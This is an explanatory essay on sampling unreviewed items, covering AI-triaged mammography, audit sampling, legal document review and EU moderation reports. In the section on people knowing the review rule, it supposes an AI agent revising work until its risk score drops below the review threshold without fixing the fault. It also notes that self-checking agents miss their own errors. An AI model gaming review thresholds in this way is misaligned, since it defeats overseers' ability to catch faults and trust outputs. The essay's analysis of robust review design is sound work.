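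The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether a screening programme could reserve second readings for the riskiest images. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. Only 0.2% of the women who came for screening opted out, so the participants closely resembled an ordinary screening population.

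In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could turn on marks around suspicious areas after first looking at the images without them. The researchers told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software produced no score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

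*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all participants. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the follow-up results. The table combines both sets of results, with interval cancer counts calculated from the published rates.

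| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings, an average of 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07. Both averages include consensus meetings, in which two radiologists discuss a difficult case. The AI was meant to give its top score to 10% of examinations but gave it to 7.2%, which made the reduction in readings slightly larger. Radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers at screening, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 with AI, 765 without).

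### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. It is breast screening's closest equivalent to an escaped error, although some interval cancers grow after the screening, so no reader could have seen them. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which about 20–30% of interval cancers already looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram.

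The trial's main question was whether halving the readings would cause more cancers to be missed. The researchers set a limit in advance of 20% more interval cancers than under double reading, a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed. Because the confidence interval includes 1, the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reported a 12% reduction, which is the best single estimate but could easily be due to chance.

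Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Since random assignment should give both groups similar numbers of cancers, most of the 76 would probably otherwise have been found at a later screening round, or never. Finding a tumour that would never have harmed the woman is overdiagnosis and does her no good. It also raises the measured sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found. With the same total of 355 cancers as the control group, the AI group's 82 interval cancers would have meant a sensitivity of about 77%, so roughly half of the improvement depends on the extra cancers.

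Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance on this point. About half of the additional non-invasive cancers were high-grade, the kind most likely to become dangerous, and the lowest grade did not increase. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that none of the trial's three analyses had breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, adds that the trial covered a single screening round in one country and that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

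### Every image had a human reader

Review coverage in MASAI was 100% in both groups. The trial varied the number of readings per image, so it does not test what happens when nobody reads an image. It also can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the AI's marks and scores, because the AI group used both.

Lång and colleagues broke down the cancers found among the first 40,000 women in the AI group by risk score. The last column uses their assumed reading speed and excludes consensus meetings.

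| Risk score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | about 33 minutes |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | about 4 hours |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 100 hours |

A programme short of radiologists might well stop reading the images in the bottom row. That would have removed another two-thirds of the AI group's readings and missed six of the 244 cancers. But six counts only the cancers that one radiologist per image found after seeing a low score. The trial's designers meant the score to influence readers. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an image was low-risk, but that knowledge could equally make them look less carefully. Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time, so effective coverage of the low-risk images could have been well below 100%.

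At the other end of the scale, radiologists used their own judgement. They were instructed to recall almost everyone in the top 1%, but they recalled only 189 of 490 women, and 136 of those 189 had cancer.

### A study that leaves images unread

A Spanish study published in March 2026 tested the next step. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that researchers in Córdoba compared two strategies on 31,301 women who had routine mammograms between 2022 and 2024. The first was standard double reading. In the second, the same AI system declared low-risk examinations normal with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists read the rest, about a third of all examinations, with AI support. The second strategy reduced the number of readings by 63.6%.

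The partly automated strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under double reading. It also recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%. Across the study, that was about 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls. The gains came from ordinary mammograms, while results for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional X-ray, hardly changed.

Every examination also had standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI. This made the study safe, because no woman depended on the AI alone. It also let the researchers see what the AI would have missed, at least among the cancers that radiologists can find. But the study compared the two strategies only on paper, and radiologists may behave differently in a programme where they know that nobody else will look at two-thirds of the images.

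The total also does not show how many cancers the programme misses in unread images, which is the number that matters most for those images. The total can rise despite these misses, because AI support can help radiologists find more cancers in the third of images they do read. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* gives an idea of the loss. In those Norwegian records, declaring the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores normal would have missed 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found. At Córdoba's standard detection rate, that would be one missed cancer for about every 9,000 women screened.

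The threshold determines how many images go unread, and researchers don't always choose it by looking at errors. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes a simulation whose designers set the threshold in advance to exclude about half the examinations. A threshold chosen this way fits the workload to the available staff, but someone still has to check whether the risk in the excluded half is acceptable.

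### Errors where the score is low

The 1.8% covers only cancers that radiologists caught, and the AI does much worse on those they missed. In the Norwegian records, the tenth of examinations with the highest scores contained 93% of the cancers found at screening but only 38% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared an older and a newer version of Transpara. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the cancers that two radiologists had missed would therefore have gone to a single reader.

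Some groups of patients may fare worse still. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool for mammography* examined women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. Of 18 interval cancers, the AI had given the earlier mammogram a low score in eight and marked the correct spot in only three. Eighteen cases are too few for a precise rate, but they suggest that average performance can hide worse results in some groups. Human readers may not make up for the AI's errors, since Sánchez reviews small or non-randomised studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

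The usual safeguard is to check a random sample of the low-scored items, but when errors are rare, the sample must be large to find any. If radiologists had read only a random tenth of MASAI's 30,464 low-risk images, they would have read about 3,000 and expected to find 0.6 cancers. More than half the time they would have found none, which would have told them little about whether the score had become less reliable. MASAI had a better source of information because interval cancers eventually cause symptoms and Sweden records them in a cancer registry. A wrong paragraph in an AI-written report is seldom discovered so dependably.

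A review rule based on scores also needs a plan for outputs without one. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* followed women screened in Aberdeen in 2023. An old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of the total, from reaching the AI. The AI's exclusion criteria then excluded 10.4% of the remaining examinations, so more than a third of the women had no score. MASAI sent such cases to two readers. A company whose software treats a missing score as a low one would leave outputs without scores unreviewed.

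### Picking dollars instead of invoices

Financial auditors have no risk score for each invoice, but they know its amount. In monetary-unit sampling, they draw a sample of dollars and examine the whole invoice that contains each selected dollar. A $20,000 invoice is therefore 40 times as likely to be selected as a $500 one.

The auditors first set a tolerable error, the largest total overstatement they could accept without objecting to the accounts. The sample size is then

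n = book value × confidence factor ÷ tolerable error

For a ledger of $10 million, a tolerable error of $300,000 and a confidence factor of 3, the sample size *n* is 100. The confidence factor comes from the same calculation as the upper bound of 3/*n* for Utah's clean reviews. If 100 randomly chosen dollars are all correct, the auditors can be 95% confident that no more than 3% of the ledger, or $300,000, is wrong. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of invoices.

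Dividing the ledger by the sample size gives a sampling interval of $100,000. The auditors list the invoices with a running total and pick a random starting point within the first $100,000, such as dollar 37,412. They then pick dollar 137,412, dollar 237,412 and so on. An invoice of $100,000 or more cannot fall between two picks, so the auditors will always examine it. A smaller invoice's inclusion probability is its amount divided by $100,000.

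Suppose the ledger contains three sizes of invoice:

| Invoice amount | Number | Total | Inclusion probability | Expected number examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 20 | $4 million | 100% | 20 |
| $20,000 | 200 | $4 million | 20% | 40 |
| $500 | 4,000 | $2 million | 0.5% | 20 |

The auditors make 100 picks but examine only about 80 invoices, because each $200,000 invoice contains two of the picks. Coverage is 1.9% by item and 48% by value.

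### Weighting the errors found

If some invoices are more likely to be selected than others, the sample gives a biased estimate of the total error unless the auditors correct for it. If each invoice of a certain size had a 20% chance of selection, each one in the sample represents five in the ledger, so the auditors count its error five times. In general, they divide each error by its invoice's probability of selection and add up the results. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which is right on average as long as the auditors know the probabilities and none is zero.

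Suppose the auditors find three overstated invoices, one of each size:

| Invoice | Overstated by | Inclusion probability | Weight | Estimated error in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $10,000 | 100% | 1 | $10,000 |
| $20,000 | $1,000 | 20% | 5 | $5,000 |
| $500 | $100 | 0.5% | 200 | $20,000 |
| Total | $11,100 | | | $35,000 |

The $100 error contributes more than half of the estimate. Simply scaling up the $11,100 by the share of invoices examined gives about $586,000, which is too high because it treats the 20 largest invoices as typical of the other 4,200. Scaling by the share of dollars examined gives about $23,000, which is too low because the small invoices had the highest error rate and hardly any of them were examined.

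Audit manuals usually present the correction differently, multiplying the fraction of the invoice that is wrong by the sampling interval. For the smallest invoice, that is 20% of $100,000, which is again $20,000. The two methods are equivalent because dividing an error *e* by a probability of *x*/100,000 is the same as multiplying *e*/*x* by 100,000.

The $35,000 is a best estimate, and the auditors also need an upper limit. With no errors in the sample, that limit would be $300,000, exactly the tolerable amount, and each error raises it. On the usual tables for 95% confidence, these three errors put the limit at about $353,000, so the auditors can't conclude that the total error is tolerable, even though their best estimate is far below $300,000. They would need roughly 20 more picks without errors to bring the limit back down to $300,000. An auditor who expects a few errors should therefore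 plan a larger sample.

The same weighting applies to any review of AI output that checks some items more often than others. If staff read every output with a high risk score and one in 20 of the others, the error rate among the outputs they read will overstate the rate for all outputs. To correct for this, they have to count each error found in the second group 20 times.

### Small items and zero amounts

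Value-weighted sampling only partly suits the refunds and contracts company. The company's output for the week was worth $1,018,000. With a tolerable error of 3%, or about $30,500, the formula again gives 100 picks. Each $10,000 contract change has a 98% chance of selection and each $20 refund has a 0.2% chance, so staff would examine fewer than two refunds a week.

Even if all 900 refunds were wrong, the $18,000 loss would be within the week's tolerance. Over a year, the same fault would cost $936,000 and affect 46,800 refunds. The weekly samples would include about 92 of them, enough to make the pattern obvious to anyone who pooled the results and looked at refunds separately. A manager who checked only whether each week passed could miss it for a long time.

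Dollars also measure only one kind of harm. Refused refunds move no money, so they have no chance of selection. An auditor who sampled Cigna's medical payments by dollars paid would never have picked one of the 300,000 denials. Recording an amount too low also makes it less likely to be selected. If an agent recorded a $100,000 contract as $1,000, the contract's chance of selection would fall from 100% to 1%. To find missing or understated debts, auditors therefore start from other records, such as later payments and suppliers' statements.

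### When people know the rule

A review rule changes people's behaviour once they know it applies to them. Tumours can't react to MASAI's threshold, but an employee who knows that a manager must approve any payment above $100,000 might avoid review by splitting a larger payment, which is easy to do. US banks have to report cash deposits above $10,000, and enough customers split their deposits to avoid the report that Congress made the practice a crime.

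Suppose someone slips $200,000 of false invoices into the ledger above and scatters them through it. The chance that at least one turns up in the review depends on the method of selection and on how the person divides the money:

| False invoices | Review everything above $100,000 | Random sample of 80 invoices | Monetary-unit sample, 100 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of $200,000 | 100% | 2% | 100% |
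| Ten of $20,000 | 0% | 17% | about 89% |
| 400 of $500 | 0% | over 99% | about 87% |

A fixed cut-off catches nothing if the fraudster keeps every false invoice below it. A random sample of invoices is very unlikely to include a single large false one. Monetary-unit sampling works against all three frauds because $200,000 contains two picks on average, whether it is in one invoice or 400. The starting point must be unpredictable. If the auditors always began at dollar 50,000, somebody who controlled the order of the list could place false invoices between the picks. An examiner must also recognise the false invoice, which is less likely if it is one of hundreds of routine $500 bills.

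Review based on risk scores is easier to evade than review based on amounts of money if people can see the scores in advance. An employee, or an AI agent trained to get its work accepted, could revise a document until its score fell below the threshold without fixing the fault. The company could hide the score until submission, but submitters could still learn something about the rule from rejected work. Giving every output a minimum chance of review is more robust, because no score would guarantee that an output will go unreviewed.

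A minimum chance of selection also makes the estimate less variable. With a 0.5% chance, one $100 mistake in the sample added $20,000 to the estimated total, and without that invoice the total would have been $20,000 lower. Raising the minimum to 5% would cut the weight on that mistake from 200 to 20, but would require examining about 200 of the $500 invoices instead of 20.

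## Document review in lawsuits

Reviewers who skip low-scored items don't learn what those items contain. American lawyers have argued over this in court since 2012, because one side in a lawsuit chooses which documents to leave unread and the other side wants to know what is in them.

In discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which the parties exchange evidence, each side searches its own files and hands over the relevant documents. A large company may have millions of emails to search. At $5 a document, the price a defendant gave in a 2012 case, reading three million documents would cost $15 million.

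Technology-assisted review is the usual way to cut the cost of document review. Senior lawyers label a few thousand documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a model learns from the labels and scores every document. Lawyers read the documents that score above a cut-off, hand over the relevant ones and leave those below the cut-off unread. This is exception-based review, with the model's score as the flag. In a newer version, continuous learning, the model re-ranks the remaining documents as lawyers make decisions, and the lawyers keep reading from the top until they find few relevant ones.

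### The elusion test

Suppose a model scores 1,000,000 documents and flags 200,000, and lawyers read the flagged documents and find 120,000 relevant. Review coverage is 20%, and precision, the share of flagged documents that are relevant, is 60%. Neither figure measures recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Recall is 99.9% if the 800,000 unread documents include 100 relevant ones, and 55% if they include 100,000.

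People are bad at estimating recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, experienced lawyers and paralegals used keywords to search 40,000 documents about a train accident. They believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%.

The remedy is to draw a random sample of the unread documents and read it, much as laboratories re-read a tenth of the smear slides that passed. Lawyers call this the elusion test, and elusion is the share of unread documents that turn out to be relevant. If a sample of 1,500 contains 30 relevant documents, elusion is 2%. That implies about 16,000 missed documents, and recall is

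120,000 ÷ (120,000 + 16,000) = 88%

Each sampled document stands for 533 unread ones, the weighting auditors use. The exact 95% interval for 30 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 is about 1.35% to 2.84%, so the number missed could be between 10,800 and 22,700, and recall between 84% and 92%.

The test's accuracy depends on the people who read the sample. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, recommend not telling these readers how the model classified each document, because they may be inclined to agree if they know the model rejected it. They also cite research in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents. If the lawyers in the example miss 30% of the relevant documents they read, in both the flagged set and the sample, the test still gives 88%. But the true number of relevant documents would be about 194,000, and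 the 120,000 that the lawyers hand over would be only 62% of them.

### How courts came to accept it

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, Judge Andrew Peck (2012) issued the first US court approval of technology-assisted review. The case was a sex discrimination suit against the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL, with over three million emails to search. Peck accepted a plan with seven rounds of training, after which MSL's lawyers would read a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents. MSL also promised to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it had read to train and test the software.

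A sample of 2,399 documents gives a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of two percentage points in a collection of about three million. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes how this figure became "an odd fixation" in the field. The calculation assumes that about half the documents are relevant, but the share among discarded documents is usually tiny. A margin of two points is too wide to be useful when the share is around 1%.

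MSL had wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at a cost of $200,000. Peck refused to fix a cut-off before anyone had seen how many relevant documents lay below it. He also declined to limit in advance how many relevant documents the final sample could contain, because one "smoking gun" might matter more than several routine emails. He was right that a plain count treats all misses alike, but the sample is too small to rule out smoking guns. If none turned up among the 2,399 documents sampled, there could still be about 3,700 in the discarded emails. Without a limit set in advance, each side can also argue afterwards that the result supports its position.

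The parties had already agreed to use the software, so Peck did not order anyone to use it. He compared it with the realistic alternatives rather than with perfection, and cited a study in which people read an average of 1.9% of the documents in technology-assisted reviews.

Sampling the discarded documents also works for older methods such as keyword search. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the documents that a keyword search had left out. The court found that the defendant had not shown this to be too burdensome, according to the National Law Review. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors and commentators who suggest that only the software needs testing, and not keyword filters or manual review. Recall is the share of all relevant documents in the collection that the review finds, so it should count those lost at any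 stage. If keywords discard 30% of the relevant documents before a model sees them, and the model finds 90% of the rest, recall is 63%. An elusion test that samples only the model's rejects would miss the 30% lost to keywords.

### Language models as the reviewer

With large language models, lawyers write an instruction describing what counts as relevant, test it on a small sample and revise it, rather than first labeling thousands of examples. The model then classifies every document and gives its reasons. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) compared one such tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, with human reviewers' decisions and found recall of 89% and precision of 85%. Some of the disagreements may have been the humans' mistakes. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, cite a study in which human reviewers had recall of about 55% and a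 language model 96%. They also warn that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer and may make reviewers trust it too much.

As of March 2026, no court had ruled on this kind of review. In *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, Cameron (2026) described a mock hearing at which the judge approved it based on recall and precision. Cameron argued that relying on those figures was the problem.

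On 1 July 2026, the court in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* accepted a generative model's final decisions on relevance. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), a former judge, calls it the first federal decision to do so. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow its files to 204,444 documents, and Relativity's aiR then made the final decision on each one. People checked samples from each category. Under the older method, lawyers read every document above the cut-off. In this case, most of the documents handed over may never have had a human reader. The plaintiffs had not contested the use of the tool. *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*, from ComplexDiscovery, notes that the order binds no other court.

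The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the model, but Judge Laurel Beeler refused. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) reports that she held LinkedIn had met its duty by disclosing that it used the tool, and that the plaintiffs had to show a specific deficiency before they could examine the process. This rule stops parties from raising each other's legal costs on mere suspicion. But the elusion estimate would most readily reveal a deficiency, and only LinkedIn could produce it.

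Parties can avoid this by agreeing on terms beforehand. Six days later, a judge in the same district approved an agreed protocol in *James v. Cerebras*. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), each side must disclose its instructions to the model, report any change within three business days, and sample the documents the AI excluded, at 95% confidence with a two-point margin of error. The parties expect no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be relevant (the elusion rate).

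### When relevant documents are rare

A 3% limit on elusion does not guarantee high recall. In the example of a million documents, it would allow 24,000 misses and recall of 83%. If the lawyers had found only 2,000 relevant documents among the 200,000 flagged, the same 3% would mean recall of 8%. In a collection where 2% of documents are relevant, a party that read nothing and handed over nothing would meet the limit. Elusion is therefore informative only alongside richness, the share of the whole collection that is relevant, or the number of relevant documents found. The law firm Sidley reports that lawyers in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) disagreed over whether recall or elusion was the right test.

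Recall is also hard to estimate when relevant documents are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, of which an early sample suggests 10,000 are relevant. The model flags 8,500, and a sample of 1,500 unflagged documents contains ten relevant ones. That puts recall at 67%, with a range of 41% to 83%. The range is wide partly because the calculation treats the total of 10,000 as exact. If lawyers had read all 8,500 flagged documents and confirmed about 6,700 as relevant, the same sample would imply a range of about 53% to 80%, which is still too wide to settle a dispute over recall.

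In the table below, 800,000 documents are unread in every case and true recall is always 88%. Only the number of relevant documents changes.

| Found by lawyers | Missed | Likely result of a 1,500 sample | Recall consistent with that result | Sample needed to expect 30 | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 16,000 | 30 relevant | 84–92% | 1,500 | $7,500 |
| 12,000 | 1,600 | 3 relevant | 72–97% | 15,000 | $75,000 |
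| 1,200 | 160 | none | 43% or more | 150,000 | $750,000 |

The test adds less than 1% to the $1 million cost of reading the flagged documents in the first case and 75% in the last. Reading all 800,000 unread documents would cost $4 million, or $250 per missed document in the first case and $25,000 in the last. A party that can't afford the larger sample has to report the wide range.

Reviewers can read fewer documents by choosing their samples carefully. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) notes that they can sample the flagged and unflagged parts at different rates, and that errors are most serious where a part is large and relevant documents are few. Reviewers should therefore do most of their reading in the unflagged part. Suppose nobody had read the 200,000 flagged documents, as may happen with a language model, and a sample of 1,500 put precision at 60%. The uncertainty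 in that figure would shift recall by less than half a point either way, compared with about four points for the uncertainty in elusion. Lawyers can also sample more heavily just below the cut-off, as long as the lowest-ranked documents still have some chance of being selected.

It is tempting to reuse one sample for two purposes. In continuous learning, lawyers often set aside a random sample of documents, read on until the review has found, say, 80% of the relevant documents in that sample, and then report 80% recall. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, proved that this overstates the result on average, because reviewers stop the first time chance pushes the estimate over the line. With a target of 50% and *n* relevant documents in the sample, expected recall in a large collection is

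½ × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

which is 45.5% for ten documents and 49.5% for 100. They recommend stopping slightly later, by a rule they derive, and taking larger samples. The extra sampling usually pays for itself, because with a small sample the lawyers must read far past the target to be sure of having reached it.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers met the same problem when measuring how well tests detect disease. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a man's blood level of prostate-specific antigen is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* defines partial verification bias as the error that occurs when only some patients get the definitive test. If those are the patients with positive results, sensitivity (the medical term for recall) comes out too high, and specificity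 (the share of healthy people whom the test clears) comes out too low.

The document example shows how large the error can be. The second column counts all the documents, using the estimate from the sample, and the third counts only the documents someone read.

| | All documents | Documents read |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, flagged | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Relevant, not flagged | 16,000 | 30 |
| Irrelevant, flagged | 80,000 | 80,000 |
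| Irrelevant, not flagged | 784,000 | 1,470 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 99.98% |
| Specificity | 91% | 1.8% |

The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, estimates the rate of disease separately among positive and negative results, then weights each rate by how common that result is. With *f* for the flagged share of documents, *a* for the rate of relevant documents among them and *b* for the rate among the rest,

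sensitivity = *f·a* ÷ (*f·a* + (1 − *f*)·*b*)

In the example, this is 0.12 ÷ 0.136, or 88%, so the elusion test is the same as the medical correction. The formula works only if, among items with the same flag, the choice of which to check does not depend on which are faulty. A random sample meets this condition, unlike customer complaints.

Verification bias has been common even among specialists. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found that corrections are unreliable when the test misses few cases, because the estimate then rests on a handful of patients. Lawyers struggle in the same situation.

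### Filters on AI output

A company that has people read only flagged AI output is in the position of the lawyers before the elusion test. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs a month, a filter flags 1,000, and reviewers find every error among those. They find 400 errors one month and 200 a few months later. Two very different changes could explain the fall:

| Per 10,000 outputs | Before | Agent improved | Filter got worse |
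|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| Errors found among the 1,000 flagged | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Escaped errors | 100 | 50 | 300 |
| Errors expected in 500 random unflagged outputs | 5.6 | 2.8 | 16.7 |

The last two columns differ only in the results from the sample of unflagged outputs. The reviewers' own figures are identical, and a manager would probably report an improvement in both cases.

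The filter is especially likely to miss errors if the agent flags its own output. An agent that misreads a type of contract clause will probably misread it again when checking its work, and will report high confidence. The sample of 500 unflagged outputs also needs an independent reader. If the company gives them to the model that passed them, the model will find almost no errors and the company will conclude that the filter works.

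A model retrained only on the documents it ranks highly can miss the same kind of evidence indefinitely. Suppose lawyers looking for evidence of price-fixing label emails that mention prices, but some of the employees involved wrote about "golf" instead. The model ranks the golf emails low, so nobody reads them or corrects the ranking. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore recommend periodically sampling low-ranked documents, and note that well-designed tools mix some random documents into the lawyers' queue. A company that retrains its filter on reviewers' corrections also needs to give reviewers some randomly chosen items, or each new version will learn only about the kinds of error that the previous one flagged.

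Detecting a broken filter takes a smaller sample than measuring recall precisely. Suppose reviewers check 500 unflagged outputs a month and an alarm goes off if they find 11 or more errors. The alarm would go off by chance about one month in 40, and it would detect the worse filter in the table more than nine times out of ten. At $2 a check, the sample costs $1,000 a month, half as much as reading the 1,000 flagged outputs. If an escaped error costs $50, the worse filter costs the company an extra $10,000 a month, so leaving it unnoticed for a year would cost as much as ten years of sampling.

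## Content moderation on large platforms in the European Union

Social media companies run filters of this kind on billions of posts. Software checks each upload, removes some posts on its own, passes doubtful ones to a human moderator and leaves the rest online. This is exception-based review. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many posts they restricted, how often software acted alone and how many moderators they employ. The share of decisions made by people has fallen fast, but the figures cover only posts that a platform acted against.

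### What platforms have to publish

When a platform removes a post or limits its reach, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement gives the rule behind the decision and indicates whether software found the post or made the decision. Anonymised copies go into a public database that the European Commission has run since September 2023.

Platforms must also regularly publish the number of posts they took down and the error rate of their software, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and also describe their moderation staff, including the languages they cover.

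Until mid-2025 each company chose its own format for its transparency reports. The first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026 and cover July to December 2025. According to Kieran Maynard, who combined them in an online dashboard, one table separates actions by software from those by people and gives the software's accuracy, precision and recall for each language. Another gives the number of moderators by language. The Commission wrote in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that researchers can now check the reports against the database on a large scale.

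### TikTok from 2023 to 2026

The video app TikTok has published enough reports to show a trend. The 2023 figures below come from its *DSA Transparency report September 2023* and *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023*. The later figures come from coverage of TikTok's reports in the trade publication Social Media Today. Removals are given as monthly averages because the reporting periods differ in length.

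| Period | Removals per month | Removed by software alone | Other removals per month | Moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4.0 million | 45% | 2.2 million | 6,125 |
| October–December 2023 | 4.3 million | 49% | 2.2 million | 6,287 |
| July–December 2025 | 18.7 million | 93.8% | 1.2 million | 3,674 |
| January–June 2026 | 17.3 million | 94.1% | 1.0 million | 3,738 |

TikTok removed about 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), and about 112 million in the second half. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the later total includes comments for the first time. This change probably accounts for much of the increase. Software can judge a short comment with far less computation than a video, so including comments may also have raised the automated share.

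Removals involving people are easier to compare. Adding comments could only increase their number, yet it fell by nearly half between late 2023 and late 2025, so people were removing less, whatever happened to the total.

TikTok's worldwide figures for videos alone show a smaller shift towards software. Software removed 81% of the videos TikTok took down in April to June 2024, as calculated from the counts in the Daily Mirror's *TikTok releases 2Q 2024 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2024). Software's share was 87% by the last quarter of 2025.

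### Moderators as a measure of capacity

TikTok had 6,354 EU moderators in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). By the end of 2025 it had about 3,700, a drop of about 42%. It then added 64 in the first half of 2026. Meanwhile, its EU audience grew from 135.9 million monthly users in October 2023 to 189 million, so users per moderator rose from about 22,000 to about 51,000.

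In its reports, TikTok justifies using more software by citing the software's precision and the distressing material it keeps away from moderators. Social Media Today took a cut in late 2024 as a sign that the company was relying more on AI. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (2025) states that the Digital Services Act sets no specific rules on moderation resources and allows automated moderation. American law limits how many smear slides one person may read in a day, but the EU act only requires platforms to be open about their staffing and to enforce their rules diligently.

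The number of removals has roughly followed the number of moderators, at about 360 per moderator per month in September 2023 and about 270 in early 2026. These figures don't measure workload, since moderators also review posts they leave up, but they suggest that fewer moderators make fewer decisions overall.

A platform can have many moderators overall but too few in some languages. In December 2023 TikTok had 2,334 moderators for English, seven for Estonian and none for Irish or Maltese. Seven people working 40 hours a week are too few to keep two on duty around the clock. TikTok could still truthfully claim to cover at least one official language of every member state, because English is official in Ireland and Malta. In early 2024 its total number of moderators rose by 67, but Kroet reports that the company had reduced its English, French and German teams and added staff not assigned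 to any language. In 2023 such staff reviewed profiles and photos.

Other platforms' headcounts are even harder to interpret. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* by Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) points out that YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without specifying a language or explaining what they do. Meta shares its moderators between Facebook and Instagram and uses some of them for content from outside the EU, so nobody can use its headcount to calculate the number of moderators per post on either service.

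### Posts that stay up

All of these percentages exclude the software's most common decision, which is to let a post through. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in that quarter, or about 0.5% of uploads, which implies roughly 35 billion uploads. Software removed 152.6 million of the removed videos, and people had some part in removing the other 22.7 million. Those 22.7 million are 13% of removals but only six or seven of every 10,000 uploads.

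Review coverage is higher than that, because moderators also check videos they leave online. According to TikTok's 2023 reports, people review posts that software flags but can't decide on, posts users report, videos that reach a certain number of views, and some appeals. Neither report gives the number of posts people reviewed, which is needed to calculate coverage.

Staff time limits how many videos humans can review. TikTok reported more than 40,000 trust and safety staff worldwide in 2023. If 40,000 people watched videos for eight hours on each of 65 working days, they would have about two seconds per upload. At 30 seconds a video, they could cover about 7% of uploads. Actual coverage must be far lower, since many of these people do other jobs and moderators also handle comments, accounts and appeals.

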